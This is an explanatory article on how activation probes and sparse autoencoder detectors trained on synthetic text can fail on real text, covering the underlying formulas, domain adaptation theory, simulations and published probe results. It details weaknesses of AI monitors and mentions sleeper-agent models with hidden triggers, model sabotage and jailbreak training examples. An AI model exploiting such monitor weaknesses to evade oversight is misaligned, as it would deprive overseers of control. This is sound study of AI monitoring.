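# Why probes and sparse autoencoder detectors trained on synthetic data can fail on real data

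## How activation detectors are built and why they are trained on synthetic text

An activation detector is a classifier that reads a language model's internal state and flags some property of the text, such as a home address or a request for help with a cyberattack. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, needed one to catch personal data in customers' messages to its AI agents, but did not want to train it on that data. The interpretability company Goodfire therefore trained the detector on invented messages, as described in its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Developers train most activation detectors on synthetic data, which is text written for the purpose, usually by another language model. They then apply the detectors to deployment data, the text that arrives in real use. A detector can do well on synthetic test messages and still fail on real ones.

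### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so after a few layers the vector for "Jordan" can differ depending on whether the sentence is about a colleague or the country. These vectors are the model's activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers, and a 100-token message produces 100 activations at each layer.

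Most detectors read a single layer somewhere near the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B by repeatedly training probes on part of their synthetic data and testing them on the rest. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then declined slowly; they used layer 31. The method is attractive because it needs little extra computation. When the monitored model is already answering the user, its activations have already been computed, and the simplest detector adds only about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for asking Llama-3.3-70B itself to judge the text.

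### Training a dense probe

A dense probe is a small classifier, often linear, that works directly on raw activations. To train one, a developer collects texts with labels (1 if the property is present, 0 if not), runs them through the language model without changing the model, and saves the activations h from the chosen layer. The probe itself consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and a single constant b:

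p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the property is present.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Each training step on an example with label y changes w in proportion to (y − p)h. The weights thus move towards the activations of positives that scored too low and away from those of negatives that scored too high. This rule does not favour the part of h that carries the intended property. If the positives in the training set also happen to be longer or angrier than the negatives, the score will come to depend on length and anger too. A property that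 predicts the label in training but not in deployment is called a shortcut.

The formula scores one token, whereas most monitoring decisions concern a whole message. (Rakuten's detector is an exception, since it has to mark which tokens are personal data.) Pooling is the rule that turns many token scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared six such rules:

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text | Where it is weak |
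|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores | A short passage barely moves the score of a long text |
| Max | Highest token score | One stray token can raise an alarm |
| Last token | Score of the final token | The final activation must carry everything relevant |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over any window of fixed length | The window has to suit the length of the passage |
| Softmax | Average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight | Somebody has to choose how much more |
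| Attention | Average whose weights come from a second learned vector | Twice as many weights to fit from the same data |

Averaging the token scores can give a very different result from taking their maximum. Suppose a 200-token message contains a four-token phone number. Those four tokens score +6 before the sigmoid and the other 196 score −2. The mean is −1.84, which gives a probability of 0.14, while the maximum is 6, which gives 0.998. If a harmless message has 199 tokens that score −2 and one odd token that scores +3, the mean gives a probability of 0.12 and the maximum gives 0.95.

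The best rule seems to depend on the property being detected. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the entire conversation. In an informal 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that max pooling generally worked best for detecting harmful intent, though reading only the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well.

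The last step is to choose the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper about Google's language models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that gives the smallest weighted error on validation data, a set of examples kept out of training. They weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary use. If scores are generally higher or lower in deployment than on the validation data, the same threshold will produce a different rate of alarms.

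### Sparse autoencoders and SAE probes

The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom mean anything on their own. A common hypothesis is that language models represent many more concepts than the vector has coordinates, by storing them in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to pull these apart. It learns without labels, usually from a very large amount of ordinary text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describe it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

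z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z is much longer than h, but the function σ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent's direction is a column of the matrix W_dec. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the few active latents, each multiplied by the latent's strength. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent" to "feature" because what the SAE has learned may not match the concepts the language model uses. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for a small Qwen3 model, and aimed for 80 or 160 active latents per token.

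SAEs differ mainly in how σ determines which latents stay active. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this gave better reconstructions at equal sparsity than the older ReLU design, which keeps every positive value and relies on a penalty to keep those values small. JumpReLU, used in *Gemma Scope*, learns a separate threshold for each latent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch rather than to each example, so some examples can have more active latents than others. Goodfire used a variant of BatchTopK for Rakuten.

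Training balances sparsity against accurate reconstruction. The JumpReLU loss, for example, is ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for each active latent. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE no better than always returning the average activation.

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict about half of the SAE's error vector with a linear function of the original activation, so the error is not just noise. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes fitted to the reconstruction ĥ did significantly worse on unfamiliar data than probes fitted to h, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information relevant to harmful intent. A small error also doesn't guarantee good latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,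 three of the four SAE designs tested on simulated data recovered only 7–9% of the known true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

An SAE probe is a classifier that takes the latents z as input and ignores the decoder. To build one, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*) encode the activation of each training text's last token, average each latent over the positives and over the negatives, and keep the k latents whose averages differ most, with k set to 16 or 128. They then fit the same sigmoid formula to those k latents' values, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

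The encoder is trained on general text, and the developer uses the labelled data, synthetic or not, only to select latents and fit the small classifier. This is one reason to hope that SAE probes would transfer well, since a classifier with a handful of meaningful inputs has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns in the training set. However, the selection step can still pick latents that reflect such patterns. When Kantamneni and colleagues examined a probe for the phrase "living room", the eight latents with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments.

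### Why the training text is synthetic

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, calls the training data for monitoring probes "almost always synthetic". Privacy is one reason, and removing personal details from real data doesn't always solve the problem. Google's team trained partly on real user traffic with those details removed. This works for detecting cyberattacks, but it would remove the examples that a detector of personal data, such as Rakuten's, needs.

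Developers also use synthetic text because real positive examples can be rare. Checkervarty had language models write 300 examples per class. If one message in 10,000 were a true positive, a team would have to read about three million real messages to find that many. Some examples are also dangerous to collect. A real record of a model sabotaging its operator's work exists only after a model has done so, and developers want a detector before that has happened a few hundred times.

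The simplest way to make such data is to ask a language model for it. Checkervarty's basic prompt contains a task statement, a definition of the class, one contrasting example and a request for a varied batch of conversations. McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for high-stakes and low-stakes messages directly, but the texts relied too heavily on particular words. So they had GPT-4o first invent pairs of situations, such as students discovering a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and students running a school compost bin. It then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, language and style. Finally, the researchers discarded texts with middling stakes or low-confidence ratings, and texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor". The remaining texts include fewer borderline cases than real traffic,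 where they are common. The researchers applied the same rating filter to their test sets, so their scores don't measure performance on borderline cases either.

Making examples from templates takes less work. Smith and colleagues placed harmful requests after the words "How many words are in the following text", which makes the request harmless but keeps the alarming vocabulary. They also added jailbreaks, wordings meant to stop a model from refusing, to harmful requests and kept the harmful label. Kramár and colleagues inserted short attack requests into very long passages of code.

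The two texts in a contrasting pair differ in class but are otherwise as similar as possible. McKenzie and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the two messages in a pair as similar as their situations allowed. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies go further by pairing each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that has learned only the topic scores no better than chance.

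Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained a linear probe on scripted exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers "yes" or "no". Despite the small amount of training data, the probe separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly in "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. However, this misbehaviour was trained in deliberately, and misbehaviour that arises on its own may produce a weaker signal in the model's activations.

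Data that wasn't written to train a detector can also contain shortcuts. Smith and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless prompts from two existing collections. Before training, they had to remove formatting differences between them that a probe could detect, such as brackets at the end of some prompts.

### Two ways to score a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, without setting a threshold. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of positives the detector catches when its threshold lets 1% of negatives trigger an alarm. It depends only on the top of the score ranking, where a monitor on heavy traffic has to operate.

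The two can disagree. Take five positives and five negatives, and two detectors:

| | Scores of the positives | Scores of the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Detector B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |

The five positives and five negatives form 25 pairs. Detector A scores every positive above four of the five negatives, so it ranks 20 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.80. Detector B scores three positives above all five negatives and the other two above only one each, so it ranks 17 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.68. With five negatives, a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. Detector A's threshold must then be above 0.95, where it detects no positives. Detector B's threshold can be just above 0.70, where it detects three of the five.

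This also happens with real detectors, though less starkly. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on their outside test sets, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false alarm rate. Neither measure changes if every score drops by the same amount in deployment, because the ranking stays the same, but a threshold fixed in advance then misses more positives.

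### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is applied to. In the most familiar kind, the inputs change but the correct label for any given text stays the same. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to recognise "living room" in English sentences and then tested them on sentences in another language, which changed the activations but not what the probes had to detect.

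The share of positives can also change. Half the examples in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets are high-stakes. On 100 positives and 100 negatives, a probe that catches 43% of positives at a 1% false alarm rate raises 44 alarms, of which 43 are correct. If only one message in 10,000 is positive, the same probe run on a million messages catches 43 of the 100 positives and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is correct. AUROC and the detection rate are the same in both cases. In practice, the inputs often change too. Rakuten's real messages varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones, and contained the types of personal data in different proportions.

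In the third kind, the meaning of the label changes, so the correct label for the same text can change. "High-stakes" is a matter of judgement, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned how GPT-4o applies the term. Their human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but a hospital might consider a question about a standard dose routine even if GPT-4o had labelled it high-stakes. For that hospital, the probe would be wrong even on text from its training set. A high test score cannot rule this out, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts.

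## What theory and simulation predict

Domain adaptation theory studies classifiers that are trained on one distribution and used on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved its best-known result, an upper bound on the error on the new distribution. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on some users' email and then used on a new user's. The proof applies to any binary classifier, including a probe with a fixed threshold.

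### An upper limit on deployment error

For a detector h, with S for the synthetic data and T for the deployment data, the limit is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The full theorem has one more term, for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more unlabelled text.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the share of synthetic texts that the detector misclassifies, and ε_T(h) is the share of real texts that it misclassifies. A developer can measure ε_S(h) on held-out synthetic data.

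The divergence d compares the two kinds of text without labels. Any two probes of the same type disagree on some fraction of synthetic texts and some fraction of real texts. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all possible pairs of probes, is ½d. To estimate d, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart, add up its two error rates, subtract the sum from 1 and double the result. If the classifier mistakes 5% of synthetic texts for real and 5% of real texts for synthetic, d is 1.8 and ½d is 0.9. Strictly, this classifier should be as flexible as two probes combined, so a single linear one can only underestimate d.

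The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on synthetic plus real text, that any single probe of this type could achieve. If GPT-4o's labels follow a different definition of "high-stakes" from the hospital's, no single probe can match both sets of labels, and λ is large. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that nobody can compute λ in practice without labels from the new setting. A developer who relies on synthetic data lacks those labels.

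Let h* be the probe that achieves λ. On real text, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on real text than on synthetic text, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the three terms. With a synthetic error of 0.02, ½d of 0.10 and λ of 0.03, the detector's error on real text is at most 0.15.

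An upper limit on error cannot prove that a detector will fail. If ½d is 0.9, the limit is above 90%, but the detector's actual error could still be 2%. The divergence depends on the worst pair of probes, even if neither resembles the detector. If every synthetic message ends in a full stop and few real ones do, d can be large even though full stops don't affect the detector's output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a case in which a detector fails on new data. The training examples sit at odd multiples of a tiny distance along a line, and all are negative. The deployment examples sit at the even multiples, and all are positive. A detector with a single cut-off can classify either set perfectly, d is close to zero, and no point changes its label. But a detector trained on the first set gets nearly all of the second wrong, and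 λ is close to 1. The paper also proves that without labelled examples from the new setting, no algorithm can guarantee success from a small d alone or a small λ alone, even if the correct label for each text stays the same. These are worst cases, so a developer can't use them to predict whether a particular detector will fail.

One result predicts failure, but only for a particular remedy. If synthetic and real activations differ greatly, a developer might transform them until they look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that this can increase the error on real data when the share of positives differs between the two settings. Suppose half the synthetic messages are positive but only one real message in 10,000 is, and the transformation makes the two sets of activations indistinguishable. The detector must then flag the same share of both. If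 it is perfect on the synthetic messages, it flags half the real ones, and nearly all of those alarms are false. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general form of this result. If the detector is perfect in training and the activations are distributed identically, its error on real data is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the synthetic and real labels. A low value for this limit does not guarantee a low error. The 2019 paper includes a case where the limit is zero but the errors on the two datasets add up to 1.

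### A shortcut in numbers

In this invented example, a developer wants to detect personal data in messages, using activations with only two coordinates. The concept coordinate averages +1 for messages that contain personal data (positives) and −1 for those that don't (negatives). The shortcut coordinate tracks politeness. The language model that wrote the training data made its positives more polite, so this coordinate averages +2 for positives and −2 for negatives in training. In deployment, politeness is unrelated to personal data, so the average is 0 for both classes. Each coordinate varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two classes are equally common.

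For data like these, the best linear weights are proportional to the differences between the class averages, which gives (1, 2). In training, positives score 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The detector misses positives that score below 0, which is 2.24 standard deviations below the average, so it misses about 1.3% of them. In deployment, the average drops to 1 but the standard deviation is still 2.24, so 0 is only 0.45 standard deviations below the average and the error rises to about 33%. A probe that uses only the concept coordinate has an error of about 16% in both settings.

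| Probe and data | Error | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 2), training | 1.3% | 0.999 | 98% |
| Weights (1, 2), deployment | 33% | 0.74 | 8% |
| Concept only, training | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |
| Concept only, deployment | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |

The last column assumes that the developer can reset the threshold on real data. If the developer keeps the threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate in training, about 30% of real negatives trigger an alarm.

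More synthetic data from the same source would not help, because (1, 2) is already the best possible probe for that source. A held-out synthetic test set would also favour the wrong probe, which has an error of 1.3% there, against 16% for the right one. The theorem's upper limit on deployment error is too loose to be much use here, since it is at least 80% and the actual error is 33%. Two probes that cut the shortcut coordinate at −1.34 and +1.34 disagree on about 82% of deployment examples and 25% of training examples, so ½d is at least 0.57. The limit adds this to the 1.3% synthetic error and the best joint probe's λ of about 0.22.

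Using a shortcut sometimes helps. If politeness kept about a third of its training strength in deployment, the (1, 2) probe would still be slightly better than the concept-only probe. If the relationship reversed, so that real positives were as impolite as the synthetic ones were polite, the (1, 2) probe's error would be 91%.

### The case for SAE probes

An SAE probe with perhaps 16 inputs is less able to fit accidental patterns than a dense probe with thousands. If the SAE has separate latents for personal data and politeness, the developer can also inspect the selected latents and remove the one for politeness.

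Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, formalize this intuition with a theorem. They start from Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle of 1946. Every emerald seen so far is green, but each also fits the description "green until some future date, blue afterwards", so past observations alone don't settle which color to expect after that date. They propose preferring hypotheses that depend on as few features as possible. Such a hypothesis carries over to new data if the old and new distributions overlap enough on both the features that really matter and the features the hypothesis uses, even if all other features change arbitrarily.

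The condition on the features that the hypothesis uses is the hard one for SAE probes to meet. If the probe has selected the politeness latent, politeness has to behave similarly in training and deployment, and in the example it doesn't. Sparsity can even increase the deployment error. The class averages differ by 4 for politeness and by 2 for personal data, so a probe limited to one latent would use politeness under Kantamneni and colleagues' selection rule. Its error would be 2.3% in training and 50% in deployment, compared with the dense probe's 33% in deployment.

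Aaronson and colleagues also extend the argument to cases where the right answer depends only on a few directions in the feature space, rather than a few individual features. A linear dense probe depends on a single direction, so at least part of the theoretical case for simplicity seems to apply to it too.

### The case against

An SAE probe can't use anything that the encoder leaves out, and Smith and colleagues' results suggest that this includes information about harmful intent.

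An SAE can also divide concepts badly. In absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on a special case that has its own latent. For example, a "dog" latent may not activate on texts about golden retrievers because a retriever latent activates instead. Similarly, if an SAE has a general latent for phone numbers and a separate one for Japanese phone numbers, a detector of personal data could learn to rely on the general latent and miss Japanese numbers if the synthetic data contained none. In hedging, one latent mixes concepts that tend to occur together. If a latent responds to both home addresses and delivery complaints, the shortcut is part of the latent itself, and choosing different latents won't remove it.

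An SAE's encoder may also rely on which concepts usually appear together in its training text, because it calculates all the latents in one pass, using weights fitted to that text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that current training methods promote shortcuts in SAEs. A modified training objective with masking substantially improved SAE probes on unfamiliar data, which fits the hypothesis, but probes on raw activations still did better.

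In *Autoencoder for Synthetic to Real Generalization*, Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary, non-sparse autoencoders on computer-generated pictures of objects and tested them on photographs. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, a standard autoencoder scored 0.62 after training on realistic renderings and 0.42 after training on toy-like ones. This is a rough parallel to SAEs, and it would matter most for those trained on synthetic text, though most SAEs are not trained that way.

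These arguments lead to different expectations about what happens when the text changes:

| Argument | Expected result on deployment data |
|---|---|
| A few meaningful latents leave less room for shortcuts | The SAE probe loses less accuracy than the dense probe, though it may start lower |
| The encoder loses information | The SAE probe is worse on synthetic and real text alike, and falls further behind if the lost part is what carries over |
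| Latents split or absorb concepts | The SAE probe misses kinds of positives that the training set lacked |
| The encoder fits other text | Latents respond wrongly to unfamiliar combinations, and more labelled examples don't help |

### Simulating unfamiliar combinations

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model represents, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. They can check this in a simulation, where they choose the concepts and calculate the activations from them.

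In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this method to test the fourth prediction. They draw a list z of concept strengths between 0 and 1, with only a few above zero, and multiply it by a random matrix A to get a simulated activation, y = Az. Because y has fewer entries than z, the concepts' directions have to overlap. The detector's task is to tell whether the first concept is stronger than 0.5. In training, the first concept appears only alongside concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test only alongside concepts from the second half, so the test presents familiar concepts in new combinations.

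They work out the smallest case by hand. It has three concepts in two dimensions. Concepts 1 and 2 appear together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. Suppose that the three directions are 120 degrees apart, and that concept 1's direction is twice as long as the others. A linear probe that is perfect in training must ignore concept 2, since concept 2 varies freely alongside concept 1. But in two dimensions, a probe that ignores concept 2 has to respond to concept 3. Its score works out as proportional to:

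2z₁ − 1 − z₃

In training, z₃ is zero whenever concept 1 is present, so the probe makes no mistakes. In the test, z₃ can be anything from 0 to 1 and lowers the score. The probe then misses half the positives and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 75%. The error comes from the overlap between directions, so unlike in the politeness example, there is no misleading coordinate that the developer could remove.

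Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the overlap may be less harmful. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Llama-3.3-70B falls between the two, with 8,192. These figures are rough because the underlying formulas leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering every concept, which a detector for one property doesn't have to do.

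The larger simulations compare linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best sparse explanation of each activation separately instead of using a fixed encoder. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the linear probe classified about 68% of new combinations correctly. Sparse coding reached 88% when it learned the concepts' directions from at least 1,000 training examples. Classifiers on SAE latents did worse than the linear probe however many examples they had. Sparse coding that was given the true directions classified about 97% correctly, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations did contain the information needed to classify new combinations.

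To find the faulty part of the SAE, Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept its learned directions and replaced its encoder with sparse coding, which hardly improved the results. The directions themselves were mostly wrong. With 5,000 concepts, their average cosine similarity to the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. TopK SAEs reached 0.93 with 100 concepts but lost this advantage in the larger simulations. With 5,000 concepts, of which 10 were active, a TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only about 3% of those were correct.

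A better encoder isn't enough if the SAE has learned the wrong directions. In the three-concept case, a larger encoder reconstructed familiar combinations almost perfectly but mapped every new combination onto a familiar one. Sparse coding also failed to learn good directions with 5,000 concepts and did worse than the linear probe, so it isn't a ready replacement.

The experiment also tests SAEs under worse conditions than normal use. The SAEs learned from the same restricted data as the classifiers, which in many tests was only 5,000 examples. The general text used to train a real SAE probably includes many of the combinations that a detector's training set lacks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their methods on activations from two real models. Sparse coding beat linear probes there by less than 0.2 percentage points on average, but the test texts came from the same datasets as the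 training texts.

### Simulating a more realistic set of concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger simulation to test how well SAEs recover concepts. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. A few concepts are common and most are rare, as in natural text. To produce an activation, the program first selects which concepts are present, with some more likely to appear together. It then removes any concept whose parent is absent, so that "golden retriever" can't appear without "dog", and keeps at most one child of each parent. It gives each remaining concept a strength and adds up their directions, weighted by strength.

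Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million simulated activations. They matched each latent with the concept closest to it in direction, and used F1 to measure how well the latent detected that concept. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of positives detected), and a perfect detector scores 1. The best type was a Matryoshka SAE, which also has to reconstruct the activation from smaller subsets of its latents. It scored about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974.

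This supports the second and third predictions in the table, since the concepts here are straight directions and the SAEs still didn't separate them cleanly. Making the concepts more strongly correlated slightly lowered the F1 scores but improved most SAEs' reconstructions, which is what hedging would produce. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

However, the comparison is between single latents trained without labels and probes trained with labels for each concept. An SAE probe, which uses labels to combine several latents, might close some of the gap. The benchmark also draws its training and test data from the same distribution, so the dense probes' higher score (0.974 versus 0.88) doesn't show that they transfer better.

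The two simulations also give very different impressions of linear probes. This must be partly because only one of them changes the combinations of concepts between training and test. Crowding may also contribute. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 100-concept simulation has about five dimensions per active concept, while *SynthSAEBench* has about 23, so other concepts interfere less with a linear probe in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their setting has about as much overlap as a billion concepts would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly 2,000 dimensions. If that is realistic, linear probes face less interference in real models than the 100-concept simulation suggests, but nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents.

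### What simulated activations leave out

Both simulations assume that a model represents every concept as a linear direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that their simulated correlations and hierarchies are simplified, that they had no way to know which settings would match a real model, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

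Simulated activations aren't computed from text, which is the simulations' larger omission for detectors trained on synthetic text. They can't reproduce the patterns of the language model that wrote the training set, such as its tone, its formatting or its tendency to produce clear-cut cases. Each activation is also simulated separately, so the detector has nothing to pool. In real use, a longer message gives max pooling more chances of a false alarm, even if every token looks familiar.

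The labels are exact as well, so nobody can disagree about what counts as a positive.

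## Experiments that train on synthetic text and test on other text

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources. They conclude that the probes generalise robustly to real text. Deception researchers have almost no real labelled examples to test on, and their results are much less consistent.

### Making the high-stakes training set

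Each request to GPT-4o for a pair of situations combined a topic, a type of user and a reason why the stakes might be high. The pair about the chemical plant and the compost bin came from a request that combined the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm. The set has about 8,000 messages, with target lengths from about 20 to 200 words. Of these messages, 4,862 are in English and the rest are in Hindi, German or French. McKenzie and colleagues varied these properties so that none of them would become a shortcut. This seems to have worked, because probes trained on only one language, length, tone or style were still accurate on the others.

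The filter against telltale words was less successful. After the researchers removed the messages with the most misleading words, a word-counting classifier apparently still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" predict high stakes, while "delightful" and "whiskers" predict low stakes. A probe could therefore classify most of this training set correctly by tracking vocabulary.

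### Results on six outside datasets

The test sets differ a lot from the training messages, which average 99 tokens:

| Dataset | Contents | Test examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations between users and a language model, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a language model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
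| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. Probes on two smaller models did slightly worse, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The probes had learned more than vocabulary, because a classifier trained on the word statistics of the same synthetic messages did much worse than the probes on the outside datasets. But some of the probes' mistakes seem to come from relying on particular words. The attention probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". It could fail to flag prompts that advocated "responsible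 money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

The results look weaker at a low false alarm rate. At 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases. The best of the language models that the researchers prompted or fine-tuned for the same task caught 55%, but it used roughly a million times as much compute. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend either method as a standalone monitor where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, with a false alarm rate of perhaps 20–40%, and sending the texts it flags to a model that uses more compute.

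### What 32 extra examples reveal

Four of the six datasets also had development examples, kept separate from the test examples. The researchers used these to measure how much training only on synthetic text had hurt the probes' performance. They took a probe trained on GPT-4o's messages and trained it further on a small sample, half of it high-stakes, from one of the four datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC. With larger samples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B.

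Only the training text changed. The language model, the layer, the pooling rule and the source of the labels stayed the same. The activations must therefore have contained useful information that the probe trained on synthetic messages did not use. The size of the improvement is an estimate of how much information that probe missed.

Checkervarty reports an average AUROC of 0.981 for a similar probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained directly on examples from the same four datasets. This is a rough upper limit for comparison. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, trained only on synthetic messages, averaged more than 0.95 on the development examples. The two figures come from different language models, but they suggest that training on synthetic data lowered AUROC by no more than about 0.03 on these four datasets.

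This kind of estimate is too low if 32 examples aren't enough to teach the probe everything it was missing, and too high if the extra examples teach it a shortcut that works only in that dataset, such as a phrase that appears mostly in reports on serious illnesses. Even with 256 examples from the target dataset, probes did better if they had also trained on the synthetic messages.

### How robust is "robust generalisation"?

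Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, the scores depend on how it applied the label "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues address this concern with a manual check, in which the paper's main contributors rated 20 texts from each test set, with two people rating each text. Their high-stakes or low-stakes labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other's 78% of the time. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming (75% with GPT-4o and 58% between raters), where many prompts require cultural background knowledge.

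GPT-4o's labels were at least as close to a person's judgement as two people's judgements were to each other, which is reasonable evidence that the labels aren't eccentric. It's weaker evidence that they would suit somebody else, because the raters had defined the concept themselves, there were only 120 texts, and the datasets they came from had already been filtered using GPT-4o's ratings to remove ambiguous cases.

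The researchers discarded texts that GPT-4o had rated 4 to 7 out of 10 for stakes, and this probably matters more than the choice of labeller. Suppose a quarter of real positives and a quarter of real negatives are borderline, and the probe ranks only 70% of pairs correctly when at least one of the two texts is borderline. If it ranks all other pairs as well as it did in the experiment, its AUROC on real traffic would be about 0.82 instead of 0.916. These proportions are invented, but the AUROC would fall as long as borderline texts are harder to rank.

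Because the classes are balanced, the results also don't show how many alarms would be false if high-stakes messages were rare. The test sets are small, too. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes examples, so one false alarm gives a false alarm rate of 2.3%, and the single highest-scoring low-stakes example sets the threshold for measuring the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

Some of the test text is also machine-written. ToolACE is synthetic, and a language model wrote one side of each HH-RLHF conversation. Both datasets still differ from the probe's training data, so they are fair tests of transfer, but they are less informative about transfer to human writing.

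The probes also tended to underestimate how likely a text was to be high-stakes. Among texts they gave the same probability, the share GPT-4o had labelled high-stakes was usually larger than that probability. A threshold chosen on synthetic data could therefore miss more high-stakes cases than expected.

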